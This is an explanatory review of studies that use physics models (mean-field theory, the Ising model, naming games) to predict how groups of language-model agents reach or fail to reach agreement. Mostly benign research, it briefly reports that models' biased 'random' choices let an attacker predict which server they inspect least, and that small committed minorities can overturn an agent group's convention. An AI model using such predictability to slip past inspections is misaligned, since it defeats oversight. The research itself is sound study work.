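A positive h favors the first option. The group is now steady when m = tanh[β(m + h)]. Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. An agent that sees an even split chooses the first option 69 percent of the time, and a group that starts evenly split will normally settle on it. But the equation has another stable solution at m = −0.87, where about 94 percent of the agents support the second option. A large group will end up there if more than about 72 percent of its members support the second option at the start, because the influence of the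 majority then outweighs each agent's bias toward the first option. With the same β, this solution disappears once h exceeds 0.27.

De Marzo and colleagues tested this boundary on groups of 50. For each of the nine models, they took 20 random opinion pairs and ran ten simulations in which 95 percent of the agents started on the side the model did not favor. The calculated boundary correctly separated the pairs where the group stayed on that side from the pairs where it returned to the favored one. Groups of Gemma 3 27B agents always returned to renewable energy, but for more than 60 percent of that model's opinion pairs, a group can get stuck on the side the model does not favor. The figure was about 60 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30 percent for GPT-5 mini. The groups also showed hysteresis, so removing the pressure that had changed a group's opinion did not always change it back.

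The researchers warn that testing agents one at a time cannot guarantee that a group of them will behave well. Their calculation supports this, because the trapped group and the group on the favored side consist of identical agents. But they call a group "misaligned" whenever it settles on the option it would have rejected from an even start. The options include pizza and pasta, and no agent had to act on its opinion. The experiments therefore show how a group can get stuck against its members' preferences. They do not show that agents which refuse harmful requests when alone will carry them out in a group.

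The trap is predictable from single answers, because both β and h are measured from one agent's response to a list. But when De Marzo and colleagues worded the introduction to the same list in five ways, β and h changed somewhat, though the response kept its shape. An opinion pair near the boundary could therefore trap a group under one wording but not another.

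## Language-model agents on a grid, and where their randomness comes from

For agents that see only a few neighbors, physicists have a better theory than the mean-field one, at least in the simplest case. This is the two-dimensional Ising model, in which the atoms occupy the points of a square grid. With s = +1 for an atom that points up and s = −1 for one that points down, the energy of the grid is

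E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ − h Σ sᵢ,

where the first sum covers all pairs of neighbors. The *coupling* J favors agreement between neighbors, and the *field* h favors one direction everywhere. Let k be the sum of the states of an atom's four neighbors, from −4 to 4. In the usual simulation, the atom then points up with probability

P(up) = 1/(1 + e^(−2(Jk + h)/T)),

where T is the temperature. Without a field, one direction prevails across a large grid if J/T is above 0.4407. Mean-field theory wrongly puts this value at 0.25.

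According to *Emergence* (2025), many scientists doubted that interactions between neighbors alone could produce order over long distances until Lars Onsager solved the model exactly in 1944. *100 Glorious Years of the Ising Model* (Acharyya, Holovatch and Iglói, 2026) recounts that Rudolf Peierls had already proved that they could in 1936. Onsager's solution also describes the fluctuations, which are largest near the critical temperature. On a grid L atoms wide, their peak height grows as L to the power of 1.75. This exponent doesn't depend on J or most other details, so measuring it can test whether different language models follow the same law.

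### Yes or no, with four neighbors

In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) put a language-model agent on every point of such a grid. At each step, the program picked an agent at random, told it its four neighbors' states, and asked which state, "yes" or "no", it would like to have. The agents had no task and no memory. De Nobili tested three small models with downloadable weights, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral 7B, on grids from 10 × 10 up to 24 × 24, or 35 × 35 for Mistral. The study used about a billion model calls.

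The control parameter was the *sampling temperature*. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each at random according to the probabilities it assigns. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, and a high one spreads it out (*Do Language Models Mix?*, 2026). If "yes" has a probability of 80 percent and "no" 20 percent at a temperature of 1, then "yes" has a probability of 94 percent at 0.5 and 67 percent at 2.

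The groups appeared to behave like magnets, which lose their order when heated. Llama agents agreed almost completely at temperatures up to 0.2, but above 1.0 the majority's lead fell to between 20 and 30 percentage points. Phi-4-mini agents lost their agreement over a narrower temperature range, while Mistral agents stayed almost unanimous even at 3.2.

But agents can agree without influencing each other if they all prefer the same word. To separate this built-in preference from cooperation, De Nobili swapped "yes" and "no" in half of the runs, both in the prompts and when recording the replies. For Llama and Phi-4-mini, the same word won with and without the swap, by about the same lead. If agreement came only from cooperation, either word could have won in any run. For Mistral, the lead was nearly 100 points in one set of runs and about 50 in the other. De Nobili attributes this to Mistral's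 strong preference, but a fixed preference for one word would give equal leads. The order in which the prompt offered the two words may also have mattered.

De Nobili then estimated J and h for each model by counting how often agents said yes for each value of k. These estimates are already divided by temperature. For Llama at the lowest temperature, J was about 0.35 and h about 2.8. With these values, an agent whose neighbors all say no (k = −4) would still say yes 94 percent of the time. The preference is twice as strong as the combined influence of all four neighbors, which is 4 × 0.35 = 1.4. De Nobili describes it as eight times as strong as the influence of neighbors, but that figure compares it with a single neighbor. For Phi-4-mini, J was close to zero at every temperature.

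Even without the preference, large Llama groups would not have agreed, because 0.35 is below the critical value of 0.4407. A mean-field calculation would have predicted a lasting majority. The result also matters when several copies of a model vote on an answer. De Nobili argues that if the copies agree because they share a preference, their agreement is no better evidence than one copy's answer.

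### Three models, three exponents

Each model's fluctuations peaked at a different temperature, and the peaks grew with grid size at different rates.

| Model | Temperature of the peak | Exponent | Effect of doubling the grid's width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | about 0.2 | 1.75 ± 0.13 | peak 3.4 times as high |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4 to 0.5 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | peak 2.0 times as high |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 to 1.2 | 2.01 ± 0.04 | peak 4.0 times as high |

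Phi-4-mini's exponent matches the Ising model's exactly. De Nobili considers this a coincidence because agents that ignore their neighbors cannot produce the long-range correlations behind the Ising value. The peak also should not grow if the agents are independent, so something else must explain its growth.

The Mistral peak probably comes from how De Nobili combined the runs, and may reflect a difference between two sets of runs more than any fluctuation within a group. The measure of fluctuations pooled the original and swapped runs, whose leads were about 1 and 0.5. This difference alone contributes a variance of 0.0625, which the formula multiplies by the number of agents and divides by the temperature. On the 35 × 35 grid, that gives between 64 and 77, close to the reported peak of about 80, and it grows exactly as L².

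The results rule out a common critical temperature for these three models and give no support for a common exponent. But they are not a fair test of the Ising exponent, because the Ising model has no phase transition when there is a field, only a smooth change, and the agents' preference for one option acts as a field. If a single token decides the answer, raising the sampling temperature does not weaken this preference relative to the neighbors' influence, because the temperature divides both J and h by the same number. De Marzo's group avoided the problem in the experiments where every agent saw all the others by swapping the names of the options throughout each run. De Nobili swapped them only between runs, which cancels the preference in the averages, but the preference still affects every group of agents.

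A weaker form of universality may still hold, in which many models share one response curve with different parameters, because De Nobili's formula for a single agent is mathematically the same as the tanh formula with a bias that De Marzo's group used. The parameters would have to be measured for each model, prompt and temperature. De Nobili found that rewording the prompt could dramatically change the balance between J and h. Grids with an odd width also gave different exponents from the even ones in the table, and some settings had as few as six runs.

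Raising the temperature can slow agreement with one model and speed it up with another. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, studied agents that met in pairs and tried to settle on a word. Raising the temperature from 0.05 to 2 made both Llama and Phi-3 agents less consistent, but the Llama groups took longer to agree, while the Phi-3 groups agreed sooner.

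### A temperature in words

In *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (November 2026), Wang told agents the temperature instead of setting it. Each agent was told that it was an atom in the Ising model, and was given the temperature and the states of its four neighbors. If J is 1, the temperature is 4, and three neighbors point up and one down, the agent should choose up 73 percent of the time. All four models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, always chose the more probable state, even at a temperature of 10. DeepSeek and Qwen had worked out the correct probability in their reasoning. One reply included the explanation "I have no random number generator here".

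When a tool supplied a random number, the models used it correctly and their choices followed the Ising formula. But they were only carrying out a rule that Wang already knew, which a line of code could do with less computation. Wang therefore designed a task in which the agents could decide whether to act at random.

### A goal and a die

In this task, each agent takes one of three roles and has six neighbors on a triangular grid. Every neighbor in the same role counts as a conflict, and the agents' shared goal is to have none. An agent can get stuck at a *local optimum*, where any change of role would give it more conflicts even though a better arrangement of the group exists. This happens only when one neighbor shares the agent's role, two hold another role and three hold the third. The agent then has one conflict, and switching would give it two or three.

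The prompt gave agents a die, a tool that picks a role at random with weights the agent chooses, but no instructions on when to use it. Wang first tested single agents at the local optimum. Claude Opus 5.5 left the optimum on a weighted roll in 21 of 96 queries, compared with 4 of 2,096 for DeepSeek and none for GPT-6.2 Astra (496 queries) or Qwen (2,096). Without the die, no model left. On average, Claude gave a weight of 0.74 to staying, 0.26 to the role with one extra conflict and 0.003 to the worst role.

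Wang then simulated a simple rule with two measured rates: how often an agent leaves the local optimum and how often it changes role without a conflict. With Claude's rates, the simulated group had a 0.94 probability of resolving all its conflicts within 40 rounds, compared with at most 0.08 with the other models' rates.

The real groups had 81 agents on a 9 × 9 grid. After 40 rounds, GPT-6.2 Astra and DeepSeek each had 17 conflicts left and Qwen had 22. The Claude group had none after 22 rounds, and none after 34 rounds from a second starting arrangement. Its conflicts sometimes increased before reaching zero, as agents made random choices that took them out of local optima. The agents stopped choosing randomly once no conflicts remained. When a Claude agent in the group was at a local optimum, it left in 27 percent of updates, close to the 22 percent measured for agents tested alone.

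The rates came from single agents before the full grid ran, so this was a real prediction, but the test was small. Two successes are consistent with a probability of 0.94, but they would also happen a quarter of the time if the true probability were 0.5. The task was built so that occasional bad moves help, and its grid size allows a perfect solution. When Wang asked Claude for its reasons, Claude said that a neighbor in the same role would face the same choice, so one of them had to break the tie at random. But neighbors never moved at the same time, so there was no such tie to break, and the rolls helped only by freeing agents from local optima. Wang calls the results observations rather than statistics and draws no conclusions about phase transitions.

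Another experiment shows that agents do not always need a die. Twelve agents, six traveling each way, shared a circular three-lane track and saw only two cells ahead and behind. They sorted themselves into one-way lanes in five of eight runs. All four Claude groups did so, with and without the die, but took longer with it. GPT-6.2 Astra did so only once, with the die. When an agent was blocked and faced the same situation again, Claude changed its answer about half the time and GPT-6.2 Astra about one time in twenty. So Claude's answers varied when several moves were about equally good, but not at the local optimum, where staying was clearly best. Each combination of model, die condition and starting arrangement had only one run.

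### Sampling temperature and noise in decisions

Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model draws tokens. How much noise this adds to an agent's decisions depends on how the tokens lead to an answer. In De Nobili's grids the answer was a single word, so the temperature acted on it almost directly. A model that reasons first can write many arguments that all reach the same conclusion. Wang reports that a higher sampling temperature changed the wording of answers but not how often agents chose a costlier option. The "social temperature" that researchers fit to debating groups is a separate quantity, which they infer from the agents' answers.

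Raising the temperature can still make choices more variable. In *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026), GPT-4o-mini guessed which of two boxes a colored ball came from, and its guesses became more random as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. But variable choices don't necessarily have the right probabilities. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), Zhao, Du and Wang asked 11 models for random numbers from 15 distributions, one number per request. Ten of the models matched none of the distributions, and changing the temperature did not reliably help the two models where this was tested.

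*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-8B kept favoring certain digits at temperatures from 0 to 2. Training after the initial stage may be partly responsible, because the versions without it spread their probabilities much more evenly. Gu and colleagues also told Gemini models to inspect one of four servers, each with equal probability. An attacker who knew the models' habits could pick the server they inspected least and succeed at least 96.6 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent if the inspections were truly random.

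Choices that look random may depend on an irrelevant detail of the prompt. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave groups of four agents a task in which they did best if a third of them took part. The agents could not communicate. Each prompt contained an identifier, a random string of 32 digits and letters that stands for a very large number. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to take part if this number fell in the lowest third of its possible range. When each agent had a different identifier, the groups did about as well as if their members had chosen independently at random.

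When all four agents received the same identifier, the average participation rate stayed the same, but about 90 percent of the groups were unanimous, compared with about 20 percent expected if the agents had chosen independently. Telling the agents to choose randomly and independently reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Identifiers that begin with their creation time caused a different problem. They differed from one another but were all small numbers, so more than 90 percent of the agents took part.

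Ezaki and colleagues predicted both failures from single agents by measuring how the answers depended on the identifier. The average participation rate alone would not have been enough to predict them, because groups with a shared identifier usually had either no participants or four, while a rate of one third suggests one or two.

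## Language-model agents that settle on a shared name

The agents on De Nobili's and Wang's grids could see what their neighbors were choosing, but in the *naming game* an agent learns about the group only from its own recent encounters. Researchers have used the game since the 1990s to study how a population without a leader comes to use the same word for the same thing.

### The rules of the game

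In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language models play the naming game. At each step, the program picks two agents at random. Each chooses a name from a short list, usually of single letters, without knowing the other's choice. Each agent gains 100 points if the names match and loses 50 if they don't, then learns what the other chose.

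Each agent remembers its last five encounters, including both players' choices and the points scored. The program writes this memory into the prompt, along with the question of which name "Player 1" should pick next. The prompt describes a two-player game and never mentions a population, so agents have a reason to match their partner but none to seek agreement across the group. The program shuffles the list of names before every choice so that no name benefits from its position.

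Groups of 24 agents choosing from ten letters settled on a single letter with each of four models. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing from the whole alphabet, though those agents strongly preferred "A" from the start and settled on it. As on De Nobili's grids, agents that share a preference can agree without influencing each other much.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) shows how much such a preference can contribute. When all agents saw ten names in the same order, they seemed to agree without negotiating. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, agents running seven of the eight models still agreed but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and those running the eighth no longer agreed reliably.

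### A preference that single agents did not have

Ashery's group therefore looked for names that the models had no initial preference between. Without any memory, Llama 3.1 70B chose M over Q in 5,079 of 10,000 trials, which a fair coin could easily produce. Yet all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M, as did all 40 groups of Llama 3 agents and 36 of 40 groups of Llama 2 agents. The researchers call this *collective bias*, a preference between equivalent options that arises from the agents' interactions. The evidence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weak. M won in 26 of 40 groups, and a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 8 percent of the time.

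The bias comes from how agents react to their memories. After one encounter, a Llama 3.1 agent repeats a name that matched 99.4 percent of the time and drops a name that failed to match 97.3 percent of the time. Two agents that said Q and M therefore usually swap names. These first reactions barely favor either letter, but reactions after the second encounter favor M. An agent that failed to match with M and then with Q chooses M 85 percent of the time. An agent that failed with Q and then with M chooses Q only 45 percent of the time, though the two rates would be equal if the model treated the letters alike. Averaged over the eight most likely memories, the third choice is M 56 percent of the time. From then on, agents match on M more often than on Q, which strengthens M's lead.

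Ashery and colleagues point out that agents choose Q slightly more often on the second choice, before they come to favor M. Someone who measured only the first two choices could have wrongly predicted that Q would win.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may be repeating material about such experiments from their training data. They showed the game's rules to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game in which repeating a successful choice is best. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery's group answered that the models they tested treated the game as having a single partner. If agents just stuck with their first successful name, different pairs would keep different names and the group would never agree. Recognizing the game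 also doesn't explain why a group would favor the name M over Q.

The objection matters for studying how human conventions arise, but it matters less for predicting groups of AI agents, because a measured rule can be used to predict a group's behavior regardless of where the model learned the rule.

### Overturning an established name

Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a group keeps its shared name. They filled every agent's memory with successful encounters using one letter, then added *committed agents*, which always say the other letter. The table gives the smallest share of committed agents in the whole group that converted the rest.

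| Model | Group size | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. In a comparable experiment with people, the tipping point was about 25 percent. The table suggests that no single figure applies to language models, because the tipping point depends on the model and on which name the group already uses. For most of the models, the researchers waited only 30 rounds for a group to convert, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time. The Llama 3 agents also had a shorter memory (three encounters).

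### Reading the whole rule from the model

Live language models are too slow and expensive to simulate thousands of agents over many rounds. Flint et al. solved this by extracting the full rule that an individual agent follows. They limited the game to two words, so each remembered encounter has four possible results, depending on which word each of the two agents said. A memory of zero to five encounters can therefore be in 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 states.

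For each memory state, the researchers gave the model the matching prompt and recorded in a table the probabilities it assigned to the two words at the start of its answer. Simulated agents then looked up their memory in this table and chose a word at random with the listed probability. The researchers did this for Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, with eleven pairs of words that often carry social bias, such as "man" and "woman".

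Flint et al. checked the method on Phi-4 with a memory of three encounters, collecting 1,000 live answers for each of 64 states. The live answers differed from the table at the 5 percent significance level in four states, and chance alone would produce about three such differences. Simulated groups closely matched groups of live agents in the three cases compared. The method works because the prompt asks for the word first and the reasons second. If a model reasons before it answers, the probability of each word depends on that reasoning, and a researcher would have to estimate those probabilities from repeated answers.

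The table also leads to an equation for very large groups. Let x_k be the share of agents in memory state k, and let P_k(i, j) be the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. Then

rate of change of x_k = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j).

The first term counts the agents that leave state k, and the sum counts those that enter it. Every P_k comes from the table. For example, if one agent says "man" with probability 0.9 and its partner says it with probability 0.2, the chance that the first says "man" and hears "woman" is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. This is another mean-field calculation.

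A *fixed point* is a mix of memories that no longer changes. Each word has one, in which every agent remembers only that word, provided that agents with such a memory always repeat the word. To find out whether a group would stay there, Flint et al. calculated what happens if a few agents have some other memory. In effect, they calculated how many of these differing agents remain, on average, after one of them meets an agent that remembers only the shared word. If the number is below one, the disturbance dies out and the fixed point is stable, but if it is above one, the disturbance spreads.

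For GPT-4o and Phi-4, both words in each of the eleven pairs are stable, so the word a large group adopts depends on its starting point. The starting points that lead to a given fixed point form its *basin of attraction*.

### Stronger, new and reversed preferences

In groups of 24, interaction amplified some of the agents' initial preferences, reversed others, and produced group preferences where individual agents had none. GPT-4o and Llama agents that leaned toward "Mexican" over "American" formed groups that chose "Mexican" more often than single agents did. Agents that at first preferred "straight" to "gay" formed groups that usually settled on "gay", and agents that were neutral between "White" and "African" formed groups that favored "African".

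For Llama, this reversal appears only in groups of six or more. Smaller groups tend to follow their members' first preference. Two groups, each made up of a different model, can also settle on different names even when their members start with similar preferences. When the choice was between "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial tendencies, but the QwQ groups and the Phi-4 groups settled on "her", while the GPT-4o groups and the Llama groups settled on "his".

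Older theory predicts only amplification. In the standard naming game, agents keep lists of words instead of memories of encounters, and an agent with a preference favors the same word whenever it has a choice, but a language model's preference changes with its memory. Its first choice depends on only one of the 1,365 probabilities in its rule, and its later choices depend on the rest. The group's behavior therefore still depends on its members' rule when a reversal occurs. Flint et al. derived the reversals from single agents, but they needed the complete table of probabilities.

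### Certainty in large groups

Larger groups were more predictable for every model and word pair. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the probability that a group settled on "African" was 0.599 with 3 agents, 0.720 with 10, 0.981 with 100 and 1.00 with 1,000. Above some threshold size, every group that reaches agreement chooses the same word. The threshold was two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White".

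In small groups, early luck decides which word the agents settle on. A word that wins a few of the first encounters soon fills most memories, and the group agrees on it within a few rounds. In large groups, chance differences nearly cancel out, as they did among the coin-tossing agents described earlier. Very large groups therefore all start from nearly the same point and follow the rate equation to the same word. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that such an outcome is no longer a norm, because a norm must be arbitrary enough to turn out differently in another run.

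This certainty applies only to groups that start with empty memories. A large GPT-4o group that already uses the less favored word will keep it until something, such as a committed minority, displaces it. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Indirect tipping* that the minority needed rises or falls with group size, depending on the model and the words, then levels off. The rate equation correctly predicted this final level once committed agents were added to it. In one population of DeepSeek agents, a committed 3 percent could replace one word with another, but reversing the change took more than 63 percent.

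### Why size had the opposite effect elsewhere

In the experiments of De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, each agent saw a list of everybody's opinions, and with several older models, groups above a critical size stopped agreeing. The two results are compatible because group size has a different effect in each experiment.

For the agents that saw a list, the individual rule changed with group size, because a longer list weakened the majority's influence on each agent. In the naming game, the prompt never contains more than five encounters, so an agent follows the same rule in a group of 10 as in a group of 10,000, and increasing the group size only reduces the influence of chance.

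Occasional dissent also kept the larger of those groups from full agreement. In the naming game, most models almost always repeat a word once it fills their memory, so adding agents hardly increases dissent.

The studies also measured different outcomes. De Marzo's group asked whether a majority would form when neither option was favored, while Flint et al. asked which word would win. If the agents' rules treated two words exactly alike, either could win at any group size, so the winner would be no easier to predict in a large group than in a small one.

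### Groups that never settle

Two Llama cases did not fit the pattern. With "old" and "young" or "less" and "more", small groups agreed, but large ones remained mixed. The stability test explains why. For "less" and "more", a meeting between an agent with an impure memory and one with a pure memory leaves an average of about 1.2 agents with impure memories, whichever word is established, so impure memories spread and agreement does not last. For "old" and "young", agreement on one word is unstable and agreement on the other is borderline.

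These results assume that any agent can meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used the same extracted probabilities but placed the agents on fixed networks. Groups of up to 100,000 Llama agents always agreed on "young" or "old" when each agent kept the same four partners, but no group agreed when the researchers reshuffled the partners before every encounter. The agreement therefore depended on correlations between neighbors' memories, which mean-field theory leaves out.

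In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always led to agreement, the same word usually won on every network. The two exceptions were both GPT-4o pairs. In one, "she" beat "he" in 95 percent of groups of 1,000 and in all larger groups when any agent could interact with any other. When each agent had four fixed partners, "he" won in 71 percent of groups of 1,000 and in all groups of 100,000. A prediction that assumes the wrong pattern of contacts can therefore become more certain as the group grows and still be wrong.

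The share of committed agents needed to overturn a group's favored word also depends on the network. In freely mixing groups of 10,000, the median share was 17 percent for GPT-4o, 24 percent for Llama, 29 percent for Phi-4 and 44 percent for QwQ. When each agent had four fixed partners, the share fell to about 12 to 13 percent for GPT-4o and Phi-4 but rose to 31 percent for Llama. Committed agents are most effective in well-connected positions.

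*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) also tested fixed networks, using groups of 16 live Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, each with three partners and ten letters to choose from. With a longer memory, groups on well-mixed networks took longer to settle, while groups on networks with separate clusters settled sooner, but typically with several letters still in use.

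### What the predictions leave out

The complete table of choices is practical only for a small game. With ten words instead of two, each encounter has 100 possible results, and a memory of five encounters has more than ten billion states. Larger games need a simpler description of the agent. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that *fictitious play*, a rule that favors the letter recent partners have used most, described their agents' choices well. De Nobili and colleagues studied a version of the naming game in which one agent proposes a word and the other accepts or rejects it. They described the agents with two numbers, the probability π of accepting a word the listener already knows and the probability φ of accepting a new one. Their mean-field theory predicts that order grows if 3π − 2φ is greater than 1. But they measured π and φ while the groups were interacting, and both changed as the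 groups became more ordered, so they did not predict the group's behavior from single agents.

Each population that Flint et al. simulated consisted of copies of a single model. A mixed population would need a table for each model, and the researchers expect its behavior to be more complicated. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Changing the payoffs, memory length or sampling temperature did not alter the main results. When agents could add a short justification to each word, interaction still created preferences that grew stronger with group size. The team has not yet established whether reversals occur in that case.

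Flint et al. describe their results as "collective misalignment", meaning a difference between what a group settles on and what its members prefer at the start. They distinguish this from a conflict with human values, and make no claim about which word a group ought to choose. A group can be misaligned in their sense even if it settles on a harmless word, and would count as aligned if it adopted a harmful option that all its members preferred at the start.

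## Debating language-model groups fitted with a magnet model

Flint et al. could tabulate an agent's complete rule because its partners only said one of two words, but nobody could make such a table for agents that send each other arguments in free text. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) instead observed thousands of groups discussing a question and fitted a short formula from the Ising model of magnets to the agents' changes of mind. Such a formula can fit for the wrong reasons, as with the locusts, so the most informative tests use questions and networks that were not used in the fitting.

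### Eight rounds of messages

Most groups had 32 agents, all running the same model (GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3n E4B, Qwen3.5-9B or Llama 3.1 8B). They discussed either a mathematics problem with two possible answers or a political statement they could agree or disagree with, such as "Mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy". For the political statements, each agent played a person with a particular background and personality. For the mathematics problems, each agent had the worked solution to a different problem, so the agents differed in expertise.

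A fixed network determined who exchanged messages. In the random networks, an agent had three or four neighbors on average, and each tie was either friendly or unfriendly. The agent's prompt presented messages from friendly neighbors as coming from sources it tended to agree with, and those from unfriendly neighbors as coming from sources it tended to disagree with. In each round, the agent answered the question five times. Each answer counted as +1 or −1, and the agent's opinion was the average, so four answers for and one against gave 0.6. The agent then sent its neighbors a two-sentence message defending the side it had chosen more often. It remembered nothing from earlier rounds.

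El and colleagues ran every combination of four models, 60 questions and ten networks four times, for a total of 9,600 groups, and further experiments brought the total to over 10,000. They kept only the questions on which the agents' answers varied most, because a group that is certain from the start has nothing to discuss. They also told the agents to answer immediately, without reasoning. The results therefore apply to agents that are unusually easy to sway.

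### Net opinion and conviction

The *net opinion* is the average of all the agents' opinions. It is close to zero when the agents strongly disagree with each other, but also when none of them has a firm view. El and colleagues therefore used a second order parameter, *conviction*, which is the average of the squared opinions. Squaring removes the sign, so opposite opinions no longer cancel out.

| How the agents vote | Net opinion | Conviction | State |
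|---|---|---|---|
| All vote 5–0 for | 1 | 1 | Consensus |
| Half vote 5–0 for, half 5–0 against | 0 | 1 | Polarization |
| Half vote 3–2 for, half 3–2 against | 0 | 0.04 | Indifference |

Conviction rose over the eight rounds for every model and both types of question. El and colleagues describe this as a move from indifference to polarization or consensus, but they set the boundaries between these states so that each covered a third of the observations for a given model and type of question. The labels are therefore relative, and the raw values are more informative. For Gemma on mathematics, a group with high conviction counts as polarized unless its net opinion exceeds 0.994. If 31 agents vote 5–0 for an answer and the last votes 4–1 for it, the net opinion is 0.9875, so the group is labeled polarized even though it is nearly unanimous.

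Some groups abandoned their first majority. On mathematics problems, more groups switched from the wrong answer to the correct one than the reverse. On political statements, groups running three of the four models drifted to the right. The share of groups on the right-leaning side rose from 75 to 96 percent for Gemma and from 30 to 37 percent for GPT-4o-mini.

### A rule with three couplings

The fitted rule gives the probability that an agent will take the positive side in the next round. Let F be the number of friendly neighbors on that side minus the number of friendly neighbors on the other, and let U be the same difference for unfriendly neighbors. Then

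P(+1) = 1/(1 + e^(−h)), with

h = g + β⁺F − β⁻U + β₀(F + U).

The personal leaning g depends on the agent's persona and the question. The researchers calculated it from numerical summaries of those two texts, using weights that they fitted along with the rest of the rule. They did not measure it by questioning the agent alone. The other three numbers are the couplings. β₀ is the pull of any neighbor, β⁺ is the additional pull of a friendly one, and β⁻ is the push away from an unfriendly one.

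For GPT-4o-mini on political statements, the published values are β⁺ = 2.39, β⁻ = 1.08 and β₀ = 0.61. Suppose an agent has a leaning of −1, so on its own it would agree with a statement 27 percent of the time. It has one friendly neighbor and two unfriendly ones, and all three agree with the statement. Then F = 1 and U = 2, and

h = −1 + 2.39 × 1 − 1.08 × 2 + 0.61 × 3 = 1.06.

The agent now agrees with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1.06)), or 74 percent. If the two unfriendly neighbors had disagreed with the statement, U would be −2 and the probability 95 percent. These percentages are illustrative, because the researchers rescaled the neighbor sums before fitting and the example treats the couplings as weights per neighbor.

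Collecting the terms shows that a friendly neighbor has a total weight of β₀ + β⁺ and an unfriendly one β₀ − β⁻.

| Model | Friendly, mathematics | Unfriendly, mathematics | Friendly, politics | Unfriendly, politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.03 | 0.18 | 3.00 | −0.47 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1.25 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.91 | 0.51 | 1.76 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.94 | 0.36 | 2.34 | 0.32 |

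In six of the eight cases, the unfriendly weight is positive, meaning the agents moved toward the views of neighbors they supposedly disagreed with, though less strongly than toward the views of friends. The fitted weights favor consensus, because two opposing camps can last only if unfriendly ties repel agents about as strongly as friendly ties attract them, or if the agents' personal leanings keep the camps apart.

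### Accuracy on new questions and networks

Most agents keep their opinion from one round to the next, so a rule that always predicts no change would usually be right. El and colleagues therefore used *balanced accuracy*. They sorted the cases into four kinds, according to whether the agent changed sides and which side it ended up on, and averaged the success rates for the four kinds. For predictions one round ahead, always predicting no change scores 50 percent, as does always predicting the same answer.

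The table gives the range of scores across the four models and both question types. For whole runs, each method received only the agents' first opinions and had to predict all eight rounds.

| Method | One round ahead | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes | 50 | 53–65 |
| Personal leaning only | 45–61 | 45–61 |
| Leaning and the whole group's average opinion (mean-field) | 54–74 | 55–68 |
| Leaning and one coupling | 50–78 | 48–69 |
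| Leaning and three couplings | 75–86 | 61–77 |

All these scores are for questions the researchers had not used for fitting. The one-coupling version often fails because it forces unfriendly neighbors to repel exactly as strongly as friendly ones attract.

Knowing the network greatly improves predictions one round ahead, but it helps less over a whole run because errors in one round carry into the next. For Gemma on mathematics problems in new random networks, the three-coupling rule scored 68.4 percent over whole runs and the mean-field rule scored 68.3 percent. The choice of score also matters. By plain accuracy, the three-coupling rule correctly predicted 80.8 percent of Llama's political opinions over whole runs in these networks, but always guessing the more common answer got 87.4 percent.

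El and colleagues tested other kinds of network only with GPT-4o-mini. The rule, fitted on random networks, scored 85 to 98 percent one round ahead and 60 to 89 percent over whole runs. It did worst on mathematics problems in a triangular grid where all ties were friendly. When agents updated at random times instead of all at once, a modified rule predicted 78.5 percent of political opinions in new networks, but assuming that no agent changed its opinion was almost as accurate, at 76.9 percent.

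The largest group had 64 agents, half running GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek V4 Flash. The researchers refitted the rule for this group and tested it on new questions in the same network. Predicting one round ahead, it scored 82 percent on political statements and 80 percent on mathematics. Over whole runs, it scored 70 percent on political statements and 67 percent on mathematics, where the mean-field rule scored 71 percent. These results are encouraging for using one simple formula with newer models, but the test had a single network and one run per question.

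### Identical groups that end differently

The four runs of each combination had the same personas, question and network, yet they often ended differently. One run might keep its initial majority while another split or changed sides. Consistent outcomes were rare, but groups discussing one question kept their initial side in all four runs on a random network and switched sides in all four on a square grid.

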